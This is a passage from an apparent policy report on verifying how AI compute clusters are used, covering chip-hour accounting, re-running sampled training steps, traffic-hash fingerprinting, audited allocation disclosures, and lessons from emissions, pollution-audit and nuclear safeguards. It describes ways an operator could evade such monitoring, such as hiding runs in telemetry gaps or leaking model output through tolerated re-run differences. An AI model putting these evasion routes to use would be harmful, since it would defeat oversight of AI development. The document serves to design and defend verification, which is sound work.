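Utilisation is the least certain number in the table. If the training run really achieved 40% but the operator declares 36%, the run accounts for 8.9 million chip-hours instead of 8.0 million, and the whole gap disappears. A slow network or a badly tuned program could easily lower utilisation by four percentage points, so the verifier can't simply dismiss the declared figure. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a job could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem. Power measurements don't settle the matter either, because a wide range of hidden computing is consistent with the same power record.

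Training also repeats some calculations on purpose. A chip runs the data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass needs the intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many training programs discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. The forward pass is about a third of the work, so recalculating everything adds about a third to the total. For the model with 100 billion weights, that raises the total from 8.6 × 10^24 operations to 1.15 × 10^25, the figure in the table.

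The counting rule therefore decides which side of Europe's 10^25 threshold this run falls on. It also affects how many chip-hours the declared work accounts for. If the operator leaves out the repeats and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the run accounts for only 6 million chip-hours, and another 2 million seem unexplained. An operator could also claim repeats that never happened and use the time for something else. Baker and colleagues discuss how to account for duplicated operations, and a declaration should at least state whether it counts them.

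After a crash, the cluster repeats the steps since its last saved state, which causes a small error. Lablup's 14 stoppages probably led to about 15 hours of repeated work, a little over 1% of the total. The number format matters more, because a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. An auditor who uses the wrong peak speed will be off by a factor of about two.

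In a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check a provider's figures for contradictions. The hardware formula is a good way to find them. Suppose a provider declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, but lists 16,000 of these chips and 90 days of training in other documents. The implied utilisation is 7%. Either the chips stood idle most of the time or the run used far more compute than declared, and the regulator can ask which. This check can catch mistakes and careless lies, but not false figures that are consistent with each other.

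### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The arithmetic so far takes the list of jobs as true. An operator with 0.9 million chip-hours to explain could simply invent some jobs, so the verifier has to check that the declared work took place. The usual proposal is to run a small part of it again. For a training run, this takes four steps:

1. During the run, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each saved copy.
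2. Later, the verifier picks a stretch between two saved copies at random.
3. A computer that both sides accept loads the earlier copy and repeats the training steps with the declared data and code.
4. If the result matches the later copy, and both copies match their hashes, that stretch of the declaration holds up.

The operator has to hand over the hashes before it knows which stretches the verifier will examine, so it can't prepare only those stretches.

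The number of samples needed follows the same formula as for random polls, with the share of false records in place of the share of time. It doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1% of records.

In the month described above, an operator who invented jobs to cover the gap would have fabricated 0.9 million of the 13.7 million declared chip-hours, or 6.6%. A sample of 45 jobs, drawn in proportion to chip-hours, would include at least one invented job with 95% probability. If checking each sample meant rerunning 100 chip-hours of work, the whole check would use 4,500 chip-hours, about 0.03% of the cluster's compute for the month.

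A matching re-run shows that the declared calculation produces the declared result, but not that the cluster needed all the time the operator reported for that calculation, because a faster program could have produced the same weights. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. An auditor should therefore time the re-run and compare the declared program with the most efficient one known for the same job.

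Rounding also complicates what counts as a match, because the last digits of a result can change when many chips add numbers in a different order. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent work showing that inference is already reproducible to the last bit if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. They also point to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has published code that gives identical results even when the grouping changes. Commenters on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* argued about reproducibility on the forum LessWrong. One had repeated the same inference runs, some on different hardware, and traced the true randomness to a single kind of operation, in which parallel processes race to update the same number. A sceptic then conceded the point for inference.

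Even a tiny error rate matters when the verifier checks thousands of samples. If an honest operator's re-runs fail 0.1% of the time for technical reasons, a round of 3,200 samples would produce about three mismatches, the same number the verifier would expect from an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records.

The re-run also needs the model's weights and training data, which are the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which they call "a tall order".

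### Fingerprinting the traffic

Hashes of saved weights cover only the training runs that the operator chose to declare. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator's later claims have to match a record it can't change. A device on the cables between the cluster and the outside world hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the full data. Whenever the verifier picks a hash, the operator must produce the data behind it and show that the declared work generates that data.

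Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and the cluster sends one token per packet. One user's answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first hash covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the operator notes this in its own records. If the verifier challenges that hash, a secure computer runs both prompts again, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares the hashes. Larger groups of packets mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat at each challenge.

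Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. The design instead uses optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal and that inspectors can check with a microscope. The operator uses a splitter to see exactly what the device sends to the verifier, recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.

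In Cankaya's fuller design, each side brings its own computer to an isolated room in the operator's facility, and both repeat the challenged work. The room releases a verdict only if the two computers agree. An audit can go wrong in three ways:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The operator can't produce the data, or its hash is different | The operator has failed the challenge |
| The re-run gives a different output | Investigation, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault |
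| The two sides' computers disagree | No result leaves the room, and an investigation starts |

Cankaya acknowledges that a verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating or a stray cosmic ray caused it. If the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters cheating, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement collapses. He recommends measuring the ordinary fault rate before deployment and agreeing in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

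#### What it would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that only answers users, at 2,000 tokens per GPU per second. They assume a very wasteful format that sends every token in its own 200-byte message. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes over a year, which would take 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, they would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would take another 200 petabytes. Packing several tokens into a message or compressing the data could reduce both storage figures by several orders of magnitude.

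The hashing is cheap too. The same cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, a second. Twelve hashing circuits, taking up about 13% of a $4,000 programmable chip, could handle 410 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. For his complete system, with its isolated rooms and physical guards, Cankaya sets a target, not yet an estimate, of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

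Nobody has tested the device in hardware. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/8,000 of what the large cluster would need. The speed looks achievable, because other researchers have built some of the components, including devices that clean up network traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Whether the whole design would withstand a skilled attacker remains an open question, and Cankaya and colleagues call for security specialists to attack it.

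#### What the fingerprints miss

Work whose results stay in the building does not appear in this traffic. The device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out, and Cankaya and colleagues say the verifier needs other checks, such as chip-hour accounts, to find the work itself. They also assume that the cluster has no other link to the outside, which guards and inspections would have to ensure.

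Results could still leave hidden in permitted traffic. If re-runs can't reproduce every token exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could use them to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. On a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full load, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They call this the worst case, but it is by far the largest leak they found. They expect that exact re-runs could stop it, as could a device that adds just enough noise to the model's token probabilities to mask the small differences.

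The verifier might also be able to use the hashes to work out what some messages contain. A hash can't be reversed, but the verifier could hash likely messages and look for a match. A specialised chip can compute about 5 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, that is enough to try every plausible six-token sequence and about half of the seven-token ones. Putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together, would make the search infeasible.

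### Published and audited allocation

Some proposals need much less machinery. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between uses and let an outside auditor check the claim. They aim to slow AI development by moving compute away from "capabilities R&D", meaning research that makes models more capable. Lifland (2026), their colleague at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

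The proposal starts with a log of every job. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need their code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents they started. The company converts the chips into one unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Then it estimates how much compute stood idle as spares, in repairs or in new racks. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% goes to capabilities research and 7% is idle.

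A report would come out about every two weeks, with the chip conversion rates, the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe, say, 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute were mislabelled, the 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be only 45%, although a year of reports would almost certainly include one. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description and the records that the project was mislabelled.

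Dean and Larsen say this basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown gives companies a strong reason to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown, though this is an estimate and not a trial result.

A 6% error on the cluster of 20,000 chips comes to 864,000 chip-hours a month, nearly the whole gap in the worked example. At a company with a million such chips, the same error could hide the full output of 60,000 of them, which at 40% utilisation would do 10^25 operations in about five days. An audit with this error can therefore check a company's broad priorities, but it can't enforce a FLOP threshold on a single run.

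A 6% margin of error may be too large for Larsen and Dean's own purpose. On their blog, they consider capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it refers to the reported share, the true figure would be at most about 16%.

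Dean and Larsen worry most about loopholes that don't require anyone to falsify a log. A company might run some of the work on chips that belong to someone else, so that it never enters the accounts, or label capabilities research as another kind of work. Staff under pressure to meet a target may drift into either practice without telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen therefore want the reports to state explicitly that the company does neither, and to appear in documents where a false statement carries a penalty, such as financial filings. They expect that executives who have to sign such a statement would order a good deal of checking themselves.

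An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tries to avoid the labelling problem by requiring a company to use a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. If the company used this compute for capabilities research instead, publishing the results would help its competitors, so the auditor would mostly need to check that it had published everything required.

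Investors already get a rough breakdown of compute use in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. Dollars are a poor substitute for chip-hours because the price of an hour depends on the chip and the contract. The filing also describes compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and doesn't disclose how the company divides it.

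Cankaya doubts that such a split, or even a model's total FLOP, would be enough for a treaty, and wants evidence that identifies each job. He disagrees with Dean and Larsen largely because they have in mind companies with on-site auditors, while he assumes the opponent is a government working with all of its domestic companies.

### Usage records from cloud providers

When a company rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing those records to enforce US export controls. The provider would collect its allocation logs and bills for each customer, calculate the FLOP with the hardware formula, and check the total against the billed accelerator-hours. It would report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

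| | Dean and Larsen | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the records | The AI company's own job log | The cloud provider's allocation logs and bills |
| Reported figure | Share of compute for each purpose | FLOP for each customer |
| Frequency | About every two weeks | Twice a year |
| Main weakness | Work outside the log or under the wrong label | Customers who spread work across providers |

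Bills have an advantage over an internal log because the provider and the customer both hold copies and have opposite interests in the total. A provider that leaves out hours loses money, unless the customer pays in some other way. But a bill shows only how long the customer had the chips. If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or infer one from power use. Suppose a customer rents H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, for 7 million chip-hours. With a default of 40%, the estimate is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure would be 7.6 × 10^24 if the customer achieved 30%, and 1.26 × 10^25 at 50%. A default is good enough to decide which customers to look at more closely, but not to prove that one crossed a threshold.

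Customers could also stay below any reporting limit by splitting their work between several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Based on judgement rather than testing, they rate the audits as moderately effective, meaning that the audits offer real assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. They acknowledge that most of the checks in their paper depend partly on documents that the inspected party could forge.

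US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the new rule, which requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that don't answer questions about their customers automatically come under suspicion.

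The new rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once rather than the total computing it does. An auditor can check this more easily because it requires only a count of chips, with no assumption about utilisation. The rule also limits the total indirectly, since 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 380 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the limit applies to each data centre separately, however, a customer could rent 700 chips in each of five data centres and reach that total in under three months, and no single provider's records would show it.

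## Who runs the checks and how other regulators do it

Dean and Larsen's disclosures and Avellar and Grunewald's cloud audits both need an auditor, and somebody has to choose that auditor, pay it and check its work. Regulators in other fields have dealt with these problems for decades, often relying on instruments owned by the party they inspect. U.S. power plants are probably the closest case, because they measure their own emissions and report them to the government.

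### How US power plants test their monitors

Most fossil-fuel plants in the United States must continuously measure the sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide they emit. According to EPA (2021), the plants install and maintain the instruments themselves and report hourly figures every quarter, and the agency publishes them. Several of the programmes that use the figures are cap-and-trade schemes, in which a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emits, so higher figures cost the plant money.

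The testing rules are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023) reprints the schedule. Every day, the plant feeds each gas monitor a gas of known concentration. A monitor for SO2 or nitrogen oxides fails if its error exceeds 5% of its span (roughly the top of its measuring range), which is twice the error the specification allows. If a monitor with a span of 1,000 parts per million (ppm) is tested with a 900 ppm gas, a reading of 860 passes and a reading of 840 fails. After a failure, the monitor's data don't count until it passes again. A pass validates the data for only 26 hours, so the data also stop counting if the plant skips the test.

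Once a quarter, the plant repeats the test with gases at three concentrations, and the monitor's readings must be within 5% of each gas's true concentration. Staff may not repair or retune the monitor during this test.

Once or twice a year, a testing team measures the gas in the chimney with separate instruments while the plant's monitor is running. An SO2 monitor must agree with those instruments to within 10%, and one that agrees to within 7.5% needs the comparison only once a year. If the monitor reads significantly low, the plant has to multiply its later readings by a correction factor, so it has no reason to leave a low bias uncorrected. The plant doesn't have to adjust for a monitor that reads high.

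Another quarterly check resembles compute accounting. The plant divides the flow of gas up the chimney by the electricity it generated, and compares the result with the ratio from the last independent test. If the average difference exceeds a limit, which is between 10% and 20% depending on the size of the plant and whether it has corrected its readings, this leads to an investigation or a new test.

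Much of this would work for the power sensors in a cluster, whose errors are steady enough to correct. A verifier could set a tolerance, test a sample of cards and require a correction for any that read low.

Two of Part 75's rules would need to change if the operator might be dishonest. A monitor's data become invalid only from the time it fails a test, so if it broke an hour after passing a daily test, about a day of wrong readings would still count. A verifier who suspects deception should discard all data back to the last pass. The plant also runs the daily test itself, at a time it knows, so it can prepare for the test.

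### Making missing data expensive

When a monitor is out of action, the plant has to report something for the missing hours. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, sets out what to report, and the values become harsher as gaps become longer or more frequent. For SO2 the rules are:

| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Long gap |
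|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

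(For long gaps in the first two rows, the plant reports the before-and-after average instead if that is higher.)

Substitutes for missing data can overstate emissions and so use up a plant's allowances, which gives plants good reason to keep their monitors working. From 2015 to 2019, EPA found that 3,963 generating units had measured 99.4% of their hourly data and used substitutes for the other 0.6%. About 42% of the substituted hours fell in the tier most likely to overstate emissions. The figures don't show how many gaps there would have been without the rule, and a measured value can still be wrong. Each hourly value also carries a code for how the plant obtained it, and a similar code would be easy to add to any cluster's database.

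Applied to computing, the rule would make a failed collector raise the compute total instead of lowering it. In the example at the start, gaps on 8% of the servers made a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP look smaller than it was. If the chips in those servers ran at 40% of their peak speed and the verifier counted them at 100%, the total would be 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest operator with gaps on 1% of its servers would overstate its compute by only 1.5%.

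Copying the table unchanged would be a mistake because its first row is too lenient. A monitor with eighteen day-long gaps in a year still has valid data just over 95% of the time. An operator with 20,000 chips could switch off the telemetry for eighteen separate days, leave the chips idle in the hours just before and after, and report almost no compute for those days. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could do about 1.2 × 10^25 operations during the gaps, enough for an undeclared run above Europe's threshold. A verifier should probably assume that the chips ran at peak speed from the first hour of every gap.

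The penalty also works only if a higher total disadvantages the operator, as it would under a cap on compute. Under a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an operator whose largest run is 3 × 10^24 FLOP could lose a good deal of data before the penalty pushed it over the threshold. An operator that has already declared a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would also have little reason to avoid losing data, because it is already over the threshold.

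### When the firm pays its auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how this arrangement affected audit results.

The audit system already had the kinds of safeguards that AI auditing proposals tend to include. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep a client for at most three years. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, which most of them were, would have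 cost about 40,000. Auditors probably weren't taking all the samples. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or stopped auditing because they couldn't do it accurately at a profit.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 in the old system and made these changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
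2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. They sent technical staff from engineering colleges and similar institutions to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically six days later.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The table shows the share of readings for airborne dust that fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

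| | Auditor's readings | Independent repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random auditor, central payment | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors wrote down figures that just passed. The new system cut the excess of such readings from 54 percentage points to 25, a large improvement, but many doubtful readings remained. Other pollutants showed a similar pattern. When the researchers surveyed all the plants about six months after the last audits, those in the new system were also emitting less.

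A separate arm of the experiment doubled government inspections at half the plants, from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the threat of a penalty was still too many steps away. The comparison is encouraging for an AI regulator with a small staff, because changing who pays the auditor may achieve more than sending extra inspectors.

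The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also didn't make plants file their reports. About 30% in each group submitted none in 2009, and many of those plants went unpunished.

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme would need a levy on operators, a pool of qualified auditors and a random draw to assign them. The draw may be the hardest part, because few firms understand large training clusters, and most of those probably hope to sell other services to the companies they would audit. Gujarat, by contrast, had more auditors volunteering than it had places. Repeating the measurements would also be harder, because a training run may have ended by the time a second team arrives six days later, whereas a dye works pollutes in much the same way from week to week. The second team would have to work alongside the first or re-run samples from saved weights.

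Readings that cluster just under a limit are a useful warning. If a regulator received a dozen declarations between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and none just above, it would want to look at them closely. But a company may lawfully plan a run to stay below the threshold, so the pattern alone can't show whether the declarations are false. In Gujarat, repeating the measurements showed that readings were false.

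### Comparing reports with a satellite

China also requires coal power plants to monitor their emissions continuously, and tightened its limits in 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared what the plants reported with satellite measurements, which plant managers could not alter. After the July 2014 deadline, the SO2 concentrations that plants reported fell by 13.9%, while the satellite measurements fell about half as much.

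The gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A satellite measures all the SO2 above an area, including SO2 from other sources, so its figure could fall by less even if every plant reported truthfully. The differences between regions are harder to explain this way. MIT Technology Review's *Smog patrol* reports that in the "key regions", where the limit was strictest at 50 milligrams per cubic metre, the researchers found no evidence that the two sets of data corresponded. They suggest that pressure to comply may have led managers to falsify or omit readings. This fits Zou's finding that American counties near or over their limit had the most suspicious readings.

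A verifier should therefore expect false readings mainly from operators who would find a rule hard to meet, and focus its outside checks on them. For a cluster, the nearest equivalent of the satellite is a meter at the utility connection. It has the same weakness, because it measures the whole site's power use, not just the cluster's.

### What nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly

Records also routinely disagree in nuclear safeguards, the inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting material to weapons. A facility declares how much uranium or plutonium it received, shipped and holds, and inspectors measure a sample. The difference between the recorded and measured stock is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error.

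Large plants are harder to check for the same reason that large clusters are. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so it can't rely on accounts alone and also monitors the material with seals, cameras and radiation detectors.

Anomalies include broken seals, dead cameras and imbalances too large for measurement error to explain. Inspectors respond by asking the operator for an explanation, checking other records or measuring again. Most anomalies have ordinary causes. Only the agency's Board of Governors can find that a state has broken its agreement, and it uses inspectors' reports as evidence.

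In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples contradicted North Korea's account of the plutonium it had separated. The agency asked for explanations, found them inadequate, and in February 1993 requested access to two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the agency's Board found it in non-compliance. The refusal made it much easier for other governments to agree on that finding.

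War on the Rocks uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China as a test case, and its structure is similar. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Otherwise, they would argue about the meaning of every alarm from a detector like Kimpson's.

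IAEA cameras and detectors can run for months with no inspector present. They sit in sealed cases that show damage, have their own batteries and sign their data. Inspectors check the seals when they return. At important points the agency uses two devices that work in different ways, such as a seal and a camera, so that monitoring continues if one fails. If both fail, inspectors have to measure the material again.

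Outside meters and current probes on a cluster could use the same cases, seals and pairing as nuclear inspectors' cameras. But if a camera fails, an inspector can still weigh the plutonium, whereas computing leaves nothing behind to measure. If a meter is dead for a week, the verifier has only the operator's logs and whatever it can re-run. This is another reason to assume that the chips ran at peak speed during any gap in the readings.

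### Europe's energy reports from data centres

The European Union already collects self-reported measurements from data centres that hold AI clusters. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their yearly energy and water use, among other figures. At about 1.8 kW per GPU for a whole site, as at Meta, a few hundred GPUs would meet that threshold.

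Participation in the first round of reporting, in 2024, was only about 36%, according to Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*. Czechia sent no data, and in Ireland, where data centres are a heated political issue, about one in six reported. The foundation knew of no penalty for not reporting.

Even the 36% depends on an estimate of how many data centres exist. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) lists a commercial directory among its sources for such baseline figures, and operators submit most of that directory's entries themselves. A regulator of AI training would have the same problem if it took its list of clusters from the companies that run them.

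Some of the figures that data centers did report were impossible. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* quotes Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped write the Commission's report, on sites whose computing equipment had supposedly used more energy than the whole building. He wants the reporting system to flag such errors on entry. That takes one line of code, and the same kind of check would catch an operator declaring more chip-hours than its cluster could provide.

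Hinterholzer attributes part of the problem to colocation, in which one company runs the building and its customers run the servers. The building's owner knows the electricity bill but often doesn't know how much electricity the servers used. The same split arises when AI developers rent chips from a cloud company.

Outsiders can't do much to find the remaining errors, because most of the data is secret. Operators must send their figures to the authorities but may withhold them from publication as trade secrets. Of the 186 large data centres in the Netherlands in late 2025, only 44 had public electricity figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say*. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) requested the full data in all 27 EU member states, and many authorities replied that they didn't have it or that it was confidential. The reporters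 have since taken the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centres. According to the Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the first labels should appear in 2027. The labels would give the public more information, but nobody could use them to check the underlying readings. The Chinese comparison was possible only because the authorities shared what the plants had reported.

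### Where AI clusters differ

Part 75 depends on the calibration gas. A cylinder of 500 ppm SO2 is the same in Ohio and Texas, and a working monitor should read 500 ppm when tested with it. A test doesn't count if the cylinder came from a producer outside the EPA's verification programme, unless an independent laboratory has analysed the gas.

A verifier can prepare a workload whose size is just as certain. Multiplying two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns takes about 7 × 10^13 operations on any chip. But no instrument on the cluster measures operations. A power meter measures energy, and the energy per operation varies too widely to infer the number of operations from it. So a standard workload can calibrate a clock or a power sensor, but it can't turn a power reading into a FLOP count.

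The set of controls for a detector of undeclared training can't stay fixed, as it can for a sulphur dioxide monitor, because it would have to grow whenever someone invented a new way to disguise training.

What a monitor measures can also change more quickly on a GPU than at a power plant. The EPA's missing-data rules for power plants date from 1993, and although the agency has amended them since, a chimney gas analyser still measures the same gas. A driver update can change what a GPU's power reading measures. Under the EPA's Part 75 rules, a plant that repairs a monitor in a way that could affect its accuracy has to pass a new calibration test before the data count. A verifier could treat a driver update the same way. The operator would update some servers first, and the verifier would compare their readings with an outside meter and with servers still on the old driver before accepting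 the update on the rest.

If the operator is a state, the most serious difference is secrecy. The EPA can publish hourly emissions because they reveal little that a rival would want. A War on the Rocks article points out that even a series of summary reports from a cluster might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and learn more from it later, with better AI. The article draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

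The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Inspectors can count missile silos from a distance, but they have to go inside to find out whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI clusters fall between the two, since the building is easy to see but the work inside it isn't. The article proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's optical splitters are an attempt at this. The article acknowledges that it is conjecture whether any such design would hold against a determined state.

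### A shared public record

Most of these difficulties would be smaller if verifiers knew what normal telemetry from a large cluster looks like. One proposal is for publicly funded clusters to provide examples through an "Open Compute Verification Observatory". They would publish the full set of GPU counters from real jobs and label what each job was. They could later add measurements from network taps, power meters and antennas, and then signed readings.

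The argument for public clusters is that they can supply both the scale and the labels the record needs. Frontier companies have the scale but are unlikely to publish the labels, and individual researchers can label their work but have only a few GPUs. The proposal would start in Switzerland, where a public initiative is building an open model called Apertus on Alps, a cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. The initiative already publishes the model's weights and training data, so publishing its telemetry would reveal little more.

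The project is modelled on Galmon, a network of receivers that tracks the clocks and orbits of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites and publishes anything odd. Bert Hubert and a group of volunteers built it within roughly two months of a Galileo failure in July 2019, which lasted about a week and about which official channels gave little information. They could monitor Galileo independently because it has to broadcast its signal and the European Union publishes the format, whereas GPU counters stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them. The volunteers also didn't face anyone trying to deceive them, as a cluster operator might.

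One objection to a voluntary scheme is that the volunteers would be the operators nobody is worried about. A company might also join to look cooperative, then argue that stricter verification was unnecessary. Participation would probably be low too, since only about a third of Europe's data centres reported their energy use when the law required it but apparently set no penalty.

The proposal's supporters accept that a voluntary record could not verify a treaty, but they want it as a first step towards methods that could. Honest volunteers are the right people to measure false alarms, because false alarms come from honest operators. Validating a monitor like Kimpson's would take about 72,000 chip-hours without a false alarm, which 10,000 chips would accumulate in just over seven hours. A useful test would have to last much longer, because seven hours of a single job would show only that the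 monitor raises no false alarms on that job. The results might also not transfer to other hardware.

Volunteers' everyday work can't show how often a detector misses disguised training, because volunteers have no reason to disguise theirs. A public cluster could help by lending chips for trials in which one team hides a training run among the normal jobs and another team tries to find it without knowing when or where it runs. Nobody has run such a trial on thousands of GPUs.
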